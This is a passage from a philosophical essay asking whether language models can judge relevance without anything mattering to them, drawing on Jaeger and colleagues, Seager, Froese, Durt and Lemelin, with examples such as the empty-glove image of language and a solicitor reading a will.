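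Shakeri thinks this explains how a program can fail while doing well by its own measure. A hospital program designed to cut costs may deny care to the most expensive patients. A program designed to keep people clicking may promote whatever outrages them. Neither program can judge whether its measure is the right one. Shakeri admits that people also chase bad measures, but a manager who schedules her staff by algorithm may at least feel that something is wrong.

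He considers the objection that brains may also work by minimising prediction errors. He answers that a zebra does so in the course of staying alive, whereas nothing is at stake for the machine beyond the error itself.

That difference is real, but it isn't needed to explain the failures. The hospital program didn't account for the patients' suffering because its designers built it only to reduce a cost. Shakeri accepts such explanations and offers his own to describe what kind of thing is prone to these failures. Yet a language model need not care about the patients to help plan the program and generate the objection that it would harm the sickest of them, since people have often made that objection in writing.

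### Staying alive

*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) traces relevance to the need to keep rebuilding oneself, which people share with bacteria. A living cell makes the enzymes that control its chemistry, and that chemistry makes more enzymes. If the cycle stops, the cell dies. A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while, but it does not make its own parts. The need to rebuild makes some things good for a cell and others bad, without anyone having decided so.

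What matters to an organism also depends on its body. A paramecium, a single-celled swimmer, has to drill through water as if it were syrup, while a porpoise glides through and hardly notices the thickness. A machine has no such needs, and its purposes come from outside. Jaeger and colleagues therefore write that algorithms "never even encounter" the problem of relevance, rather than failing to solve it.

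By this standard, a bacterium meets the condition for relevance, though it doesn't "give a damn" in Haugeland's sense. The two accounts agree about language models for different reasons, and a machine might satisfy one but not the other.

Jaeger and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can capture relevance completely. Organisms live in a "large world", where problems are not already defined, while an algorithm works in a "small world" whose categories someone has defined. Rules of thumb don't help, in their view, because choosing the right one already requires judging what is relevant. They extend this conclusion to networks that learn without labelled examples, arguing that the designers have still framed the task indirectly.

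The argument is close to Dreyfus's regress of contexts, which trained networks seem to avoid. Jaeger and colleagues accept that algorithms can mimic the process and insist only that the imitation will always leave something out. But people don't capture everything relevant either, so unless we know what the imitation leaves out, the argument sets no limit on how well a machine might perform.

### A claim about meaning and a claim about ability

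All three accounts tend to conflate two claims that need different evidence. The claim about meaning is that relevance is always relevance to someone, so nothing is relevant to a system without concerns. The claim about ability is that such a system will fail to select the right facts. Steps 1 to 4 support only the claim about meaning. The claim about ability also requires the premise that only a being to which things matter can find out what matters to anybody.

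The best support for this addition comes from research on emotion. In *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism*, Seager develops the philosopher Ronald de Sousa's proposal that emotions are nature's solution to the frame problem. They spare us from considering everything "by controlling the salience of features of perception and reasoning". A pilot who sees a red warning light is instantly afraid and thinks of little else. The pilot must have learned this fear from experience, since nobody is born afraid of red lights. Shakeri cites the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's related observation that some patients with frontal brain damage deliberate endlessly because nothing matters to them.

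But one of Seager's own examples shows that a person with a lot at stake can still miss what is relevant. A worker was filling a petrol tanker with water to drive out the flammable vapour. When he came back to check the level, it was too dark inside to see, so he lit a cigarette lighter, overlooking the danger of the vapour even though his life was at stake. Seager replies that de Sousa's theory explains such blunders too, since an emotion works fast by shutting out most of what a person knows. People may well find what is relevant this way, but that does not show that a machine must do the same.

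The claim about ability would gain support if models kept missing unstated facts however much their makers improved them, and lose support if they caught up with people. A more exact test would vary only what is at stake for the machine. Engineers could give two robots identical training, then maintain one and leave the other to find its own power and repair its own parts. If the robot that looked after itself became better than the other at noticing relevant facts in unfamiliar jobs unrelated to its upkeep, having needs would have helped it.

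Neither a model's performance nor its statements about itself can settle the claim about meaning. In *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, Durt, Froese and Fuchs gave GPT-3, an early language model, a question from a survey about strange experiences during the Covid pandemic. It produced a first-person answer about feeling more anxious and having intrusive thoughts about the virus. A person might have written the same answer, and GPT-3 had learned from human writing.

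Better evidence would come from what the system is and what it does unprompted. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for beliefs, desires and intentions in a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act. A model that protected the same few goals across many situations, without being told to, would have something like concerns of its own. Jaeger and colleagues would still object that it did not make its own parts, and Lemelin would ask whether it could take responsibility for those goals. Researchers have to choose among these standards before they can test whether things matter to a machine.

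### Froese's dilemma

The success of language models is awkward for embodied and enactive theories of mind, which hold that a living being makes sense of its surroundings by relating them to its own needs. Many supporters inferred that a system without a living body could never master language. In *The Blind Spot* (2024), the physicists Adam Frank and Marcelo Gleiser and the philosopher Evan Thompson still held that no AI system comes close to realising relevance. Frank explained the idea behind the book in Big Think, where he called experience the precondition for everything else.

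The cognitive scientist Tom Froese replies in *Sense-Making Reconsidered* that much of the support for their position comes from the failures of earlier AI, and that language models have now overcome the problem of common-sense knowledge in practice. He argues that his fellow theorists must accept either that language models make sense of things without a living body or that such command of language does not require sense-making.

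The first answer means giving up the idea that only living things can make sense of the world. The great advantage of that idea was that it drew a clear line. Sense-making began with the first cell, which excluded rocks and thermostats. A theorist who holds that language models make sense of the world has to draw a new line and explain why it still excludes chess programs and thermostats.

In the second answer, sense-making is still linked to life, but the link is less important. Frank, Thompson and Gleiser hold that human thinking is intertwined with lived experience. But if a machine can talk sensibly about grief or train timetables without any experience, a critic can ask what experience contributes when people talk about them.

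Froese chooses the first answer, proposing that language models are a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker with a technological body. He thinks theorists should now work out which features of sense-making are universal and which belong only to organic life.

The second answer requires theorists to give up less than he suggests, however. Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, but birds still need muscles to fly. In the same way, people may need lived experience to talk as they do even if a machine can produce similar talk without it. Theorists who give this answer must still withdraw their prediction that lifeless machines would fail, and they can no longer treat fluent conversation as proof of a mind. They must also explain how the machine produces such talk.

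### The empty glove

Froese had already helped to provide one in his earlier paper with Durt and Fuchs. Durt and colleagues compare language to a glove shaped by many hands. When people speak, they slip into ready-made phrases, familiar sequences and habits of association. These guide what they can say next, and their speech slowly reshapes the glove. A language model has learned the glove's shape from people's writing. When it produces text, "an electronically controlled but otherwise empty glove" is moving, though we seem to see a living hand.

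Durt and colleagues argue that a language model needs neither to have human experience nor to simulate it, because the patterns it recombines already carry the results of human sense-making. They add that this works so well because much of what people say is itself cliché. They think that a machine passing a Turing test would explain nothing about understanding.

Durt, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, makes the idea more precise by separating context, which includes the world people live in, from co-text, which is only the surrounding words. Someone who reads that a shehnai is a sort of Indian oboe learns something about it because she already knows what music is. A model has only the relations between "shehnai" and other words. Durt grants that models can in one sense deal with relevance, which symbolic AI could not, but he maintains that numerical relations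 between words become relevant only when somebody interprets them in a wider context. He thinks the useful question is how far co-text can make up for the missing context, and he answers that it can do so remarkably well.

This supports the claim about meaning but weakens the claim about ability. If human sense-making is embedded in the patterns, a model can select what matters to people without anything mattering to it, at least on subjects people have written about. This is the idea of borrowed relevance again, but here it explains why the models succeed.

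The image of the glove may still make the models look emptier than they are. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) distinguish three levels of understanding. They argue that, provided one first says what understanding is, research on the inner workings of models makes it increasingly hard to maintain that they merely imitate linguistic patterns. If a model has internal states that track how wind instruments work, and not just which words go with "oboe", then the glove is not empty. But a system could understand oboes in this sense without caring whether anyone plays them.

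### Is someone else's goal enough?

Opponents of the argument reply that relevance requires only a goal, wherever the goal comes from. A low bridge is relevant to a lorry driver whether she or her employer planned the route. Even Jaeger and colleagues say that a feature's relevance depends on an organism's goals and on how the situation helps or hinders them. A goal typed in by a user or instilled by training seems to fit that description.

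Jaeger and colleagues would answer that the driver has made her employer's goal her own, because she needs the wages and does not want to hit a bridge. They would say that a machine has a goal only in the sense that a thermostat does, since it is the owners who want the room warm. Their opponents can reply that organisms did not choose their basic goals either. Evolution gave rabbits their appetite for carrots, much as training gives a model its tendency to answer questions. Rabbits still differ from models because a rabbit that keeps failing will starve. But starving is a consequence of choosing badly, and it is not obvious why a creature that faces it must be better at choosing.

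A more serious answer is that people never fully state the goals they give an agent, as the tests of agents on unstated requirements showed. A friend who cared about the user would notice what she had left unsaid. But the agent may only lack knowledge of what people usually want, or the habit of checking before it acts. Training on people's judgements can partly teach it both.

### Other people's concerns

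People often judge relevance for others whose concerns they don't share, as a vet does for a rabbit. A solicitor can see that her client's second marriage changes his will even if she will inherit nothing and doesn't want what he wants.

Lemelin could reply that the solicitor still gives a damn. She cares about doing her job properly, as the biologist does. She also knows from her own life what it is to lose something or to quarrel over money. Caring about her job explains why she reads every page of the file, but not how she recognises the page that matters, and a machine that never gets bored can read the whole file without caring.

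Her experience of life is harder to set aside. She can advise a father although she has no children, because she has heard and read what children mean to other people and can compare that with her own attachments. As with the vet, we can't tell from the human case whether hearing and reading would be enough on their own. Language models are the first systems that let anyone test this, and they recognise much of what matters to people, though not reliably.

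### A difference that never shows

Suppose a future model picked out the relevant facts as well as any person in every situation anyone could devise. Some opponents would say that it was judging relevance, because a difference that never shows in behaviour can't be a difference in that ability. Similarly, people accept that aeroplanes really fly, even though they aren't birds.

Lemelin denies that the same output shows the same capacity. For the solicitor, the will concerns people in a world she shares with them and could lose, whereas for the model, he thinks, there are no people or wills, only text to process. Similarly, a buyer who can't tell a perfect copy of a Vermeer from the original by eye still has every reason to care which one Vermeer painted.

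The comparison supports Dreyfus's point about significance, the way a thing matters to a being given its needs, skills and concerns. If the model has no concerns, the will has no significance for it, however good its advice. But the relevance problem is about selecting what is relevant, and we are assuming that this model does that as well as people do. Dreyfus predicted that machines without our needs would fail at this task, so a difference in significance that never affected the model's performance would not support his prediction.

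Whether anything matters to a machine might still affect what people should let it do. Shakeri argues that a human being has to make any decision with irreversible consequences, because only a being that can suffer from a mistake has something at stake. But the person who decides is often not the one who suffers, as when a judge sentences a defendant or a surgeon operates on a patient. People can hold the judge and the surgeon to account, and that is a better reason for leaving such decisions to them than any supposed inability of the machine to see what is relevant.
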